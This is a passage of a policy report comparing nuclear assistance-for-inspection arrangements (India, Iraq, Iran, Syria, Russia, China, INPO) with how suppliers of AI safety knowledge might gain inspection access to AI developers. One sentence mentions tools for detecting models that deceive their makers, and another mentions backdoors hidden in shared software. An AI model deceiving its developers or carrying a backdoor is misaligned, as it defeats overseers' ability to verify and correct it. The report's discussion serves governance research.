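Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment to India, and the Soviet Union took over as supplier. An American official wrote in a memo, held in the files of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, that the Canadians had taken pains to say publicly that the heavy water was American. Suppliers tightened their rules for later sales, but they couldn't take back what India already had. The CIRUS reactor ran until 2010, according to the National Security Archive.

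India could probably have built a bomb without the CIRUS reactor, but it would have taken longer, plausibly several years longer. It could already make some of its own fuel and had a plant for extracting plutonium. But its American-built power reactors at Tarapur were under safeguards, so it would have needed another uninspected reactor, and Canadian officials doubted that Indian engineers could get even a nearly complete one working without help.

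### Iraq and the origin of the Additional Protocol

Iraq accepted much stricter inspection than India did and still built a large secret programme. It joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where France and the Soviet Union had supplied research reactors and highly enriched fuel. After Israel bombed the larger French reactor in 1981, Iraq put much more effort into enriching uranium secretly. It did some of this work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not enter. Their job was to check the material Iraq had declared, and they found it all present.

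Iraq used all three routes. Many of its scientists had trained abroad, and its buyers told foreign companies that equipment was for civilian use. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a bomb from imported reactor fuel, although the fuel was under safeguards. Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991.

Inspectors discovered the full extent of the enrichment programme only later that year, after Iraq had lost the war and the UN Security Council had given them far wider access. The programme would surely have been slower without foreign training and equipment. But much of the equipment came through ordinary commerce, which an aid agency could not have cut off. Safeguards gave no useful warning of the secret plants, but they may have protected the fuel, which Iraq left alone for years and tried to use only when war was likely anyway.

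The IAEA could fix part of this problem under its existing agreements. In 1992 its Board reaffirmed that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared sites, and inspectors later began taking environmental samples at places they already visited. Regular access to a wider range of sites required each state's consent, so in 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol as a separate, voluntary agreement. In a separate review, GAO describes the change as a move from verifying declared material to evaluating all of a country's nuclear activities.

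When the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, most states had already joined the NPT and could claim its benefits, so the agency had little new to offer them in return for accepting the protocol. A supplier of AI safety knowledge could face the same difficulty if its inspectors later needed more access than it first requested.

### Iran

Iran's main civilian supplier is Russia, which completed the power reactor at Bushehr and provides its fuel. Iran also received about $15.6 million in technical cooperation from the IAEA between 1997 and 2007, including three projects concerning Bushehr. The State Department concluded that responsible members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would have refused to sell Iran the technology it received through the IAEA.

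Iran got designs and early parts for the centrifuges that alarmed other governments from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, rather than through civilian nuclear help. The civilian programme was more useful as a justification for enrichment. Iran has always said that it enriches uranium to make fuel for power reactors, and that claim is more convincing from a country that has such a reactor.

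#### The time between exposure and consequences

An exile group revealed Iran's secret sites in August 2002, although American officials already knew about some of the work. IAEA inspectors visited the sites the following February and later established that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The IAEA did not restrict its technical cooperation until February 2007, after a Security Council resolution, so Iran remained eligible for help for four and a half years after the sites were revealed.

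The Board held off from reporting Iran to the Security Council because Iran promised Britain, France and Germany in October 2003 that it would suspend enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol. Iran applied the protocol, without ratifying it, from December 2003 until February 2006, the month the Board reported it, according to the IAEA (2025). The threat of a report seems to have led Iran to accept deeper inspection until the Board carried out that threat.

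Iran also exploited uncertainty about the rules. In 2003 it agreed to tell the IAEA about any new plant as soon as it decided to build one. In 2007 it announced a return to an older rule, under which it had to provide the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It used the older rule to defend not disclosing an enrichment plant at Fordow until September 2009. The IAEA held that Iran couldn't change the rule on its own. But when Iran cited the same rule to withhold reactor designs, the agency's legal adviser found it difficult to conclude that this was in itself a breach. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* blames such difficulties on the lack of detail about non-compliance in the safeguards documents.

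Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran applied the protocol again from January 2016. It stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions.

#### Inspections in 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for a second time, and Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled because Israel had begun its attacks. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency also has not been able to verify a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Under IAEA guidelines, such material should be checked every month.

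In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2026). The IAEA halted almost all its remaining safeguards work in Iran after further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026. In the quarter before its Board met in November, it inspected only Bushehr, which the attacks had not damaged. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited the IAEA director general's view that nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning to the bombed sites.

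Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites again. It also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and insisted that the agency keep what it learns confidential. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reports the Iranian ambassador's argument that holding Iran responsible for the disruption is blaming the victim. Iran also has obvious reasons to hide its uranium, but its complaint matches the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors who locate the uranium may also reveal where to attack.

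Bushehr may have stayed open to inspectors partly because Iran still needs Russian fuel, which would support the view that continuing supply sustains inspection. Iran also has little to hide there, and the IAEA can't learn from a visit to Bushehr where the enriched uranium is.

Withholding civilian nuclear help would probably not have stopped Iran's enrichment, since the essential technology came from smugglers. Inspectors did not provide the first warning, but they documented the violations once they knew where to look. They also monitored Iran's declared enrichment plants until the attacks of June 2025, and governments have had much less information since.

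### Syria

Syria received about $14.5 million in technical cooperation between 1997 and 2007, only slightly less than Iran. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that American officials later identified as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria had never declared the building. It let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and then refused to let them return.

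That same year the IAEA was considering a Syrian request for a feasibility study on a nuclear power plant. Several governments, including the United States, called it "wholly inappropriate" to approve the study while Syria was not cooperating fully with the investigation. The IAEA's director general thought it inappropriate to block the study before the agency had verified the accusations. The Board approved the study in November 2008, and the United States did not try to stop it after receiving assurances that the IAEA would monitor the project closely.

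The director general reasonably distinguished an accusation from a finding, but Syria was preventing the agency from reaching a finding, so the policy protected a state that obstructed inspectors. The Board declared Syria in non-compliance only in June 2011, nearly four years after the bombing, and the Security Council took no action. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that the IAEA cannot itself punish violators and relies on the Council and individual governments to do so.

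No public evidence connects the IAEA's help to the destroyed building in Syria. If North Korea was supplying what Syria lacked, refusing that help would probably not have prevented the building's construction. Inspections at Syria's declared sites gave no warning of it.

### The 2009 review of IAEA help

GAO examined eleven years of technical cooperation and questioned the money going to countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism and to countries outside the NPT.

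| Recipient | IAEA help, 1997–2007 | GAO's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | $17.3 million | Outside the NPT |
| Iran | $15.6 million | On the American terrorism list; in breach of safeguards |
| Syria | $14.5 million | On the American terrorism list; suspected of building a secret reactor |
| Cuba | $13.7 million | On the American terrorism list |
| Sudan | $11.9 million | On the American terrorism list |
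| Israel | $3.9 million | Outside the NPT |
| India | $3.4 million | Outside the NPT |

The terrorism list is a poor guide to which countries might be building a bomb. GAO cited no suspected weapons work in Cuba or Sudan, but Iran and Syria are more troubling cases.

IAEA officials gave several reasons for not excluding any country from the programme. Its principles rule out political conditions that the agency's Statute does not provide for, and the Statute does not require NPT membership. Staff judged requests on technical merit and on their value for a country's development. They said that only the Board could restrict help, even to a state it had found in breach. The head of the programme told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it, and that involving as many countries as possible mattered more than excluding some on political grounds. Other officials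 added that the programme's benefits keep countries involved in the agency, including in its safeguards.

This last argument has some merit, because a state that leaves the agency may no longer be inspected. But help that arrives regardless gives a state no reason to accept more inspection. In 2007, 62 states and territories without an Additional Protocol received 46% of the money. Of these, 17 lacked even a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and 13 of the 17 were NPT members that had missed the treaty's deadline for concluding one. The IAEA did attach conditions to particular projects and technologies, but otherwise the programme at the centre of the nuclear bargain did not require states to accept inspection in exchange for help.

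#### Whether the help was dangerous

Most of the money went to projects with little connection to weapons. Health projects received 28% of the 2007 total and food and agriculture 13%, while nuclear power received under 4%.

Between 1998 and 2006, American experts screened 1,565 proposals for weapons risks, but for 97% of them they saw only the title. They flagged 43 as possibly risky, and the IAEA approved at least 34 of these. The State Department could document how it had responded to the experts' concerns in only one case, the Arak reactor. The IAEA's safeguards staff had done their own reviews since 2004 but kept the results secret, even from member governments.

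The State Department objected that nobody had shown that any project in the four listed countries had contributed to a weapons programme. GAO replied that there was too little information to be completely confident that none had. Both were right, and the IAEA's secrecy made the disagreement hard to settle.

GAO suggested that Congress consider withholding the American share of funding for projects in the listed countries. According to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Details Nuclear Aid to Terrorism Sponsors*, the State Department opposed this, partly because it would "anger states in the developing world". Congress considered legislation in 2011 but did not pass it.

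Other changes did follow. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Aloise, 2011), GAO's testimony to Congress, reported that the IAEA was giving governments information about proposals earlier. The IAEA also cut the programme's fields of activity from 140 to 30, limited each country to eight active projects, and set up an electronic system for staying in touch with former fellows. According to GAO's later record of the reforms, fellows do not have to use this system or report what they are working on. The State Department stopped accepting fellows from the listed countries for nuclear studies in the United States. But the IAEA did not adopt GAO's proposal to reduce help to members that failed to pay their contributions. State Department officials thought the proposal would conflict with members' right to assistance. If members could not lose help for missing a payment, they were unlikely to agree to lose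 it for refusing the Additional Protocol.

### What made the help easy to abuse

Canada and the United States had more leverage over India before they delivered their nuclear help than after. In 1956 Canada could have refused to build the reactor without inspections, and until 1960 the United States could have refused to sell the heavy water unless India ruled out explosions of every kind. Ten years later American officials were arguing about the meaning of "peaceful" with a government that already had the water. An AI developer that received a technique for "safety research" could similarly argue that making its model more capable was part of that research, unless the two sides had specified the forbidden uses before the supplier shared it.

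Civilian nuclear help could also be used in places that inspectors did not check. An engineer trained for a civilian project can work at any site, but routine inspections in Iraq covered only declared material. This gap would be at least as large for an AI technique, which a developer could copy from an inspected project to a secret one with almost no effort.

Iran and Syria also benefited from the time it took to prove a violation, and they could lengthen that time by refusing access. A supplier could remove this advantage by stopping its help whenever a recipient refused access, without waiting for proof of a violation. This rule would sometimes punish an innocent recipient with real secrets to protect, and it would work only if the supplier still had something the recipient needed.

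## Cases in which nuclear safety knowledge itself was shared

India, Iraq, Iran and Syria mostly received help with reactors, fuel and training. In a smaller group of cases, suppliers offered ways to prevent accidents, theft or unauthorised use. Some were governments helping a rival protect its nuclear weapons, and others were electricity companies helping one another run reactors. In most of these cases, outsiders also gained access to sites that the owners normally kept closed.

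### Locks for a rival's weapons

A nuclear-armed state has a selfish reason to make a rival's weapons safer, because an unauthorised launch could hit it. Yet governments have often refused to help. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tries to explain why in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Much of his evidence concerns the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

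The first of these locks were simple enough that an official could explain the idea in a conversation. Later versions are built deep into the weapon, so an engineer who helped another country install one would probably learn something about that country's weapon or reveal something about American ones.

Ding argues that this difference in complexity strongly affects what governments share. A supplier can share a simple method by describing it, but a complex method depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people pick up by working together and can't fully write down, so the two countries' scientists have to cooperate in person. Governments will accept the risk of leaks only if those scientists already have a working relationship and some trust.

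He uses archives and interviews to test the argument on four cases in which the United States was the potential supplier. In the early 1960s, the Kennedy administration told the Soviet Union about its new locks, partly through a public speech. After the Cold War, American and Russian laboratories knew each other well enough to cooperate on more complicated methods. The United States withheld comparable technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after its 1998 nuclear tests. Pakistan later accepted American training and security equipment, but it kept Americans away from its weapons and worried that any lock they supplied would contain a hidden off switch.

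The United States shared the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, which admitted no inspectors in return. Once Soviet engineers had heard the idea, the United States had nothing left to withhold. A supplier of a complex method has a stronger case for access, because its staff need to be on site to do the work. But that arrangement requires trust in advance, and governments usually want inspections because they lack trust.

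Four cases can't show whether trust between scientists matters by itself, because scientists tend to get on better when their governments do. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that a complex method is hard to transfer at a distance.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example of the locks to AI. It suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, and that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. But technical help might also advance China's AI capabilities, so it considers risk-management protocols and incident reporting safer subjects. Because discussing these subjects reveals little, it also gives a developer little reason to let anyone into its laboratories.

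### Visits to China's weapons laboratories

In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. He walked through the tunnels and took rock samples home for analysis. His hosts asked for American help with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recounts that the US Energy Department refused on the ground that the NPT did not allow it. That objection looks weak, because the treaty's ban on helping others make nuclear weapons applies to states that don't have them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had obtained help with the locks from Russia.

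Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what he describes. He believes the cooperation was right, so he may overstate its benefits, but his account of what visitors saw is unusually detailed.

In June 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and several sites of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which runs the country's nuclear weapons research. Only two of them were full weapons scientists, as the Chinese knew, and the other three had ties to American intelligence. The United States was less open, and the Energy Department refused when a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada test site in 1994.

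Hecker took four colleagues to the academy's main site at Mianyang in October 1994, partly to find out whether China was guarding its nuclear material properly. He thought they learned far more than Americans had before. Their hosts said China needed a few more nuclear tests to make its weapons safer. Hecker did not know that the academy was carrying out a test at Lop Nur that week.

According to a later history that Hecker cites, the test demonstrated the principles of a more advanced warhead, which eventually helped China put several warheads on one missile. The talk of safety was at least partly true, since another test in 1996 demonstrated an explosive that is less likely to go off by accident. But even visitors with extraordinary access could not tell how much of the programme was about safety.

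#### What the Chinese scientists wanted

Most of this access came before the United States had provided much safety help. The US government was worried about espionage, and when the State Department approved a formal exchange between the laboratories in July 1994, it limited the exchange to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Joint projects began in 1997. The most important event was a week-long demonstration of systems for guarding and tracking nuclear material, held at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998. By then the Americans had lost their close ties with the weapons scientists.

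The academy was much more interested in basic science than in protecting nuclear material. Hu Side, a former head of the academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on such protection and related tasks. Hecker thinks the academy wanted above all to learn how American laboratories trained people and organised research. Russia's weapons institutes were meanwhile working with the academy on science relevant to weapons, and Russian published sources contain few references to joint work on security.

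In the acceptance condition, then, V was small for the people whose facilities were most important to inspect, and V₀ was large. If the United States had demanded inspection in return for security advice alone, the academy would probably have refused.

#### Why the exchange ended

In 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the Chinese government broke off contact with the American laboratories. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified design information through espionage, but it urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts before giving them up. Hecker, who is not a neutral source because he ran Los Alamos for most of the period, maintains that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage there.

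The two sides nearly resumed cooperation in 2004. A Chinese general asked for a letter saying that their past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The accusations had humiliated China's weapons scientists at home, where many people came to believe that the scientists had depended on stolen American designs. The talks therefore failed over the scientists' reputation, not over what visitors might see or what the help was worth.

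Cooperation with civilian institutes lasted longer. For example, American and Chinese agencies improved protection at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. NTI co-hosted an unofficial meeting of experts near Beijing in July 2026.

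### American money and Russian secrets

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that someone would steal or sell Russia's nuclear material. In 1994 the United States and Russia began an exchange on the safety and security of warheads. Scientists from their weapons laboratories worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on ways to verify disarmament. They agreed on security rules beforehand and shared procedures and general techniques instead of weapon designs. The two governments let the exchange agreement lapse in 2005.

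A much larger American programme paid for fences, cameras, alarms and accounting systems, and made access an explicit condition. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) explains that the Energy Department required entry to buildings to design the security systems and confirm their installation. The Defense Department likewise had to confirm work at warhead sites before paying for it. By 2002, the two departments had committed $1.8 billion, with very uneven results.

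| Russian sites | Work done by about January 2003 | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian and naval fuel sites | 85 of 110 buildings finished | Mostly sufficient |
| Nuclear weapons complex | 14 of 133 buildings finished | Refused at 74% of buildings |
| Navy warhead sites | Improvements at 33 of 36 sites | Good; the navy had asked for help |
| Defence Ministry warhead stores | About a third of the supplied fencing installed | Refused |
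| Biological research sites | Improvements at 2 of 49 sites | Often refused |
| Chemical weapons stores | 2 of 7 sites nearly finished | Good |

The donor and the type of help were broadly the same throughout, so differences in the offer's value probably explain little of this pattern. Russia refused access mainly where visitors could learn the most. GAO reported in 2001 that Russian officials' fear of revealing national security information was holding up work on several hundred tonnes of nuclear material.

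American officials thought Russia's Health Ministry kept them out of five biological sites because taking part might amount to admitting that the sites had belonged to the Soviet weapons programme. An AI developer could similarly worry that accepting a tool meant for models that deceive their makers might amount to admitting that it has such models.

Russia gave good access to its chemical weapons stores, but it had already declared that stockpile and was letting international inspectors visit. Earlier inspection had made the help easier to accept, whereas supporters of the exchange expect help to make inspection easier to accept.

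In January 2003 the US government largely stopped helping sites that supported deployed weapons, because better security there might also strengthen Russia's armed forces. Many of the Russian navy's sites supported such weapons, so the United States cut back its help to the navy, which had given it the best access.

Access may have improved with time. According to GAO, the Energy Department counted 175 buildings as secured by the end of fiscal year 2006, up from 99 in January 2003, although the later programme also covered other countries. But Russia never let the programme into major facilities in three of its closed nuclear cities.

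#### Access as a price and as a by-product

Russia formally had to grant access in return for American help, but the Americans mostly used that access to check that Russia installed and used the equipment they supplied properly. They could enter a building they had agreed to protect, but they had no right to search another building for a secret programme. China, which had made no such agreement, let Americans see its weapons sites in the hope of scientific exchange and could stop at any time.

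American negotiators also had only a weak threat. If Russia denied them access to a site, they could refuse to pay for its fence, but the plutonium there would then be easier to steal and might end up in a bomb used against the United States. Some in Washington would have worried more about this than anyone in Moscow. Withholding an AI safety technique would be a weak threat for the same reason.

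In December 2014 Russia ended nearly all the cooperation in response to American sanctions over Ukraine. GAO found in 2020 that the most recent direct assessments of security at the sites dated mainly from 2014 or earlier. Russia kept the equipment and training, but the United States could no longer observe the sites directly. Russia has since indicated that it will discuss nuclear security only if the United States also discusses nuclear energy, safety and science, which means it now asks for useful technology before it will accept help with security.

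### How American reactor operators inspect one another

Electricity companies have accepted much more regular inspection than these governments did. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators recognised the problem in time, but the lesson never reached Three Mile Island.

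A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

INPO's central activity is the plant evaluation, which happens about every two years:

1. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies studies the plant's records and recent problems.
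2. The team spends about two weeks at the plant, where it watches operators and repair crews at work and interviews staff.
3. It compares what it has seen with INPO's standards and discusses its findings with the plant's managers.
4. INPO gives the company a confidential report and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.
5. The company sets out how it will fix the problems, and later teams check whether it has.

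INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes from every plant and circulates the lessons. A team member who sees a good maintenance routine during a visit can take it back to their own company. Inspections produce much of the knowledge that members share, so members always have more to gain from the next round of visits. This gives INPO an advantage over a supplier with only one technique to offer.

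#### Who learns the result

The public does not see INPO's reports or ratings. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, can read the evaluations but generally does not keep copies. A campaign group sued for access to other INPO safety reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish such information. INPO's defenders argue that staff would say less if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside the industry to judge whether INPO is too lenient.

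*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed chief executives every company's ratings by name. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is owned by the operators it insures, requires them to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when setting premiums. A bad rating can therefore embarrass a company and raise its premiums, even though INPO cannot fine it or close its plant.

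#### The safety record

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The plants produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% in the 2000s.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, requiring better training and control rooms, and companies had good commercial reasons to keep their reactors running. INPO's reviews also missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage as it grew over several years.

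### Reviews across borders

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 persuaded operators elsewhere to found a similar organization, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, with members on both sides of the Cold War. Like INPO, it sends teams from other companies to review plants and keeps the findings confidential.

Tokyo Electric Power belonged to WANO for more than two decades before the 2011 accident at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. WANO's reviewers at that time concentrated on how people ran a plant and paid little attention to its design, so they were unlikely to notice inadequate defences against a tsunami. After the accident, WANO broadened its reviews to cover emergency preparations and some aspects of design, and its members agreed to host a review every four years instead of every six.

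The IAEA offers a more public kind of review. Since the early 1980s it has sent Operational Safety Review Teams to power stations when governments invite them. About a dozen experts spend up to three weeks at the plant, make recommendations and usually return about 18 months later to see what has changed. These visits are separate from the IAEA's safeguards inspections, which check whether nuclear material has been diverted.

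| | INPO | WANO | IAEA safety review |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a review happens | About every two years | About every four years | When a government asks |
| Who receives the findings | The company; the regulator can read them | The operator | The government, then usually the public |
| Financial pressure | Ratings affect insurance | No worldwide equivalent | None built in |
| If the plant ignores the advice | Pressure from other executives, with the NRC in the background | Mainly pressure from other members | Possible embarrassment |

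A government can choose which plant to show the IAEA and when. The United States, which has by far the most reactors, has tended to invite a team only about every three years. France has been much more willing to invite them. Because governments choose the plants, those that most need a review may be the least likely to get one, and a good report on one plant reveals little about the others. But the reports normally become public after 90 days unless the government objects, so people who live near a reactor can learn more from an IAEA visit than from one by INPO or WANO.

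### Why the operators opened their plants

INPO had little knowledge to offer when the American companies joined it, because they founded it within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident and it had not yet evaluated any plants. They all feared another accident. The NRC had stopped issuing new operating licences for a time, and the cleanup at Three Mile Island would eventually cost about $1 billion. Another accident anywhere in the country might have led the government to close plants whose operators had done nothing wrong.

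Direct liability for another company's accident was a smaller concern at first. In 1979, federal law already required every operator to contribute if the damages from an accident exceeded the responsible company's insurance, but only up to $5 million per reactor for each accident. Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988, when INPO had been inspecting plants for years.

Expert advice did not bring serious changes at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania until the regulator closed the plant and the owner's industry peers blamed its leaders. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that senior management was to blame, and the chief executive and president soon left. Rees concludes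 that INPO's influence depends heavily on the NRC's backing.

The knowledge probably does more to explain why the arrangement has lasted. Fear of another Three Mile Island must have faded over 45 years, yet the companies still send some of their best people to inspect one another's plants. Better-run plants also earn more. But membership is a condition of the companies' insurance, so it is unclear whether any of them would stay for the knowledge alone.

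The operators also had less to hide than an AI developer does. In 1979 most American electricity companies were monopolies in their own areas, so a visitor from another company was seldom a competitor, and C in the acceptance condition was low. Some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, and INPO survived, which suggests that rivals can inspect one another. But reactor operators sell identical electricity and rarely win customers with a secret design, whereas AI companies that test one another's models have to protect the methods that keep them ahead.

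Lithuania is a rare case in which a supplier of safety help demanded outside examination in return. In 1994 Lithuania accepted a grant from a Western fund to improve the Ignalina power station, which had two reactors of the Chernobyl type. In exchange, it let foreign experts take part in a detailed safety analysis of the plant and promised not to replace the reactors' fuel channels when they wore out, which would limit how long the reactors could run. Lithuania urgently needed the help because it relied on Ignalina for most of its electricity. It also had few secrets of its own to protect there, having inherited the plant from the Soviet Union only a few years earlier. Persuading Lithuania to close the plant took a much larger inducement, membership in the European Union. It promised to shut the reactors in order to join, and did so in 2004 and 2009.

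## Technical studies of what AI can offer and what inspectors must see

Lithuania badly needed the help it received for Ignalina and had few secrets to protect there. An AI developer will rarely be in that position. Its willingness to accept inspection depends on what a supplier can offer and what inspectors would have to see, and researchers have studied both.

### What a supplier could offer

A safety technique is a way of building or running a model, such as a training method or a monitor for dangerous requests. Developers often want these techniques, but companies and universities publish many of them. A supplier can withhold an unpublished technique until it leaks or someone else works it out.

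Evaluation tools combine software and test questions, which differ greatly in price. The software puts the questions to a model and records the answers. Rost notes that the UK's AI Security Institute gives away its version, Inspect, as open source. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that an international network of government institutes used Inspect and a Singaporean counterpart, Moonshot, in a joint trial. A supplier that offered such software in return for inspection would be offering something the developer can already get for free.

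The questions can be much more valuable, but only while they stay secret, because a model's score means little if it has trained on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, therefore keeps a reserve of questions that no model has ever processed.

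A supplier can't give those questions to a developer without making them useless for testing. It can instead offer to run the test and give the developer a result that customers and regulators have more reason to believe. The supplier has to examine the model to do this, so the service includes some inspection. However, a developer that expects a bad result may not want a credible test.

A supplier can also offer access to a hosted model, one that customers use over the internet while it runs on the supplier's computers. A laggard would value access to a leader's model, but the leader already has its own. A strong model can help its users write code and plan experiments, including for their next model.

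Nearly every developer wants more computing power. A supplier that rents it out can cut off access, but one that sells chips has much less control, because the buyer can move or resell them. Either way, the developer can use the computing power to build a more powerful system.

| Good | Who wants it | Can the supplier withhold it? | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Does it add capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
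| Safety technique | Many developers, if it also improves their products | Only while it is unpublished | No | Sometimes a great deal |
| Evaluation software | Most developers, but free versions exist | Rarely | No | Usually little |
| Test with secret questions | Developers that need others to trust the result | Yes | Yes, by refusing further tests | Little, while the questions stay secret |
| Access to a hosted model | Mainly laggards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
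| Computing power | Nearly everyone | Yes | Yes if rented, hardly if sold | Yes |

The goods that give a supplier the most lasting leverage usually also make the recipient more powerful. Secret tests are the main exception, because a developer would need new ones for each new model and could take them without learning how to build anything. But they provide leverage only if the developer cares who vouches for its models, which probably depends on customers, insurers or regulators demanding proof.

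### Safety work that makes systems more capable

The standard example of a capability externality is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of a model's answers they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems do what their users intend, but it also made them much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training. The training also lowered the model's scores on some academic tests, so safety work can reduce some abilities while improving others.

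RAND points out that RLHF works equally well for values Americans would support and for Chinese Communist Party ideology. A recipient could use it to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to produce more effective propaganda.

Methods for testing models can have a similar effect. Evaluators must draw out a model's full ability to learn the worst it could do, and the methods they use may also improve its everyday performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". In 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google found that this instruction raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Some developers have since built it into their systems.

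RAND warns that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also help someone train a model to carry them out. Even interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has in a few cases inspired designs that were more efficient but no safer. These designs made AI development cheaper for organisations with less computing power, such as Chinese companies subject to American export controls.

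It can be hard to tell from test scores whether a technique has made a model safer or just more capable. In 2024 researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and several universities compared dozens of models and found that more capable ones tended to score better on many of the tests used to measure safety. A supplier that offered a technique because it improved such a score might unknowingly be passing on capability.

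These measurements show that the externality can be large, but a supplier can't use them to predict how much a particular technique would help a particular recipient. A developer whose models already reason step by step would gain almost nothing from the 2022 instruction, while a less advanced developer might gain a lot from a training method that the leaders consider routine. To estimate the risk, the supplier would have to know what the recipient can already do, which the recipient may be trying to keep secret.

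### Which areas rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of technical safety research two hostile governments could pursue together. They consider four risks of cooperation. It might advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information such as the weaknesses of a country's power grid, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

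| Area | Main risks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Revealing details of hardware; backdoors in jointly built tools | Less challenging |
| Protocols and best practices | States bending standards to their own advantage | Less challenging |
| Shared infrastructure | Use of shared software or computing power for other purposes; tampering | More challenging |
| Evaluation methods | Spreading ways to draw out dangerous abilities; revealing national security information | More challenging |

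Research on verification scores well on safety because verification usually confirms a claim about a system without improving it. If two countries develop a method for proving how much computing power a training run used, neither learns how to train a better model. Protocols are even safer because they mostly record what everyone involved already knows.

The verdicts vary within each area. Testing whether a model produces biased or false statements is much less sensitive than testing whether it can break into computer networks, and sharing the software that runs tests is safer than sharing the most revealing tests. Bucknall and colleagues do not think governments should avoid the more challenging areas altogether.

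Their judgments are based on argument and examples, not measurements, and they assess the risks of cooperation but not its specific benefits. They also leave out cooperation on training methods such as RLHF, which are among the techniques a developer would most want.

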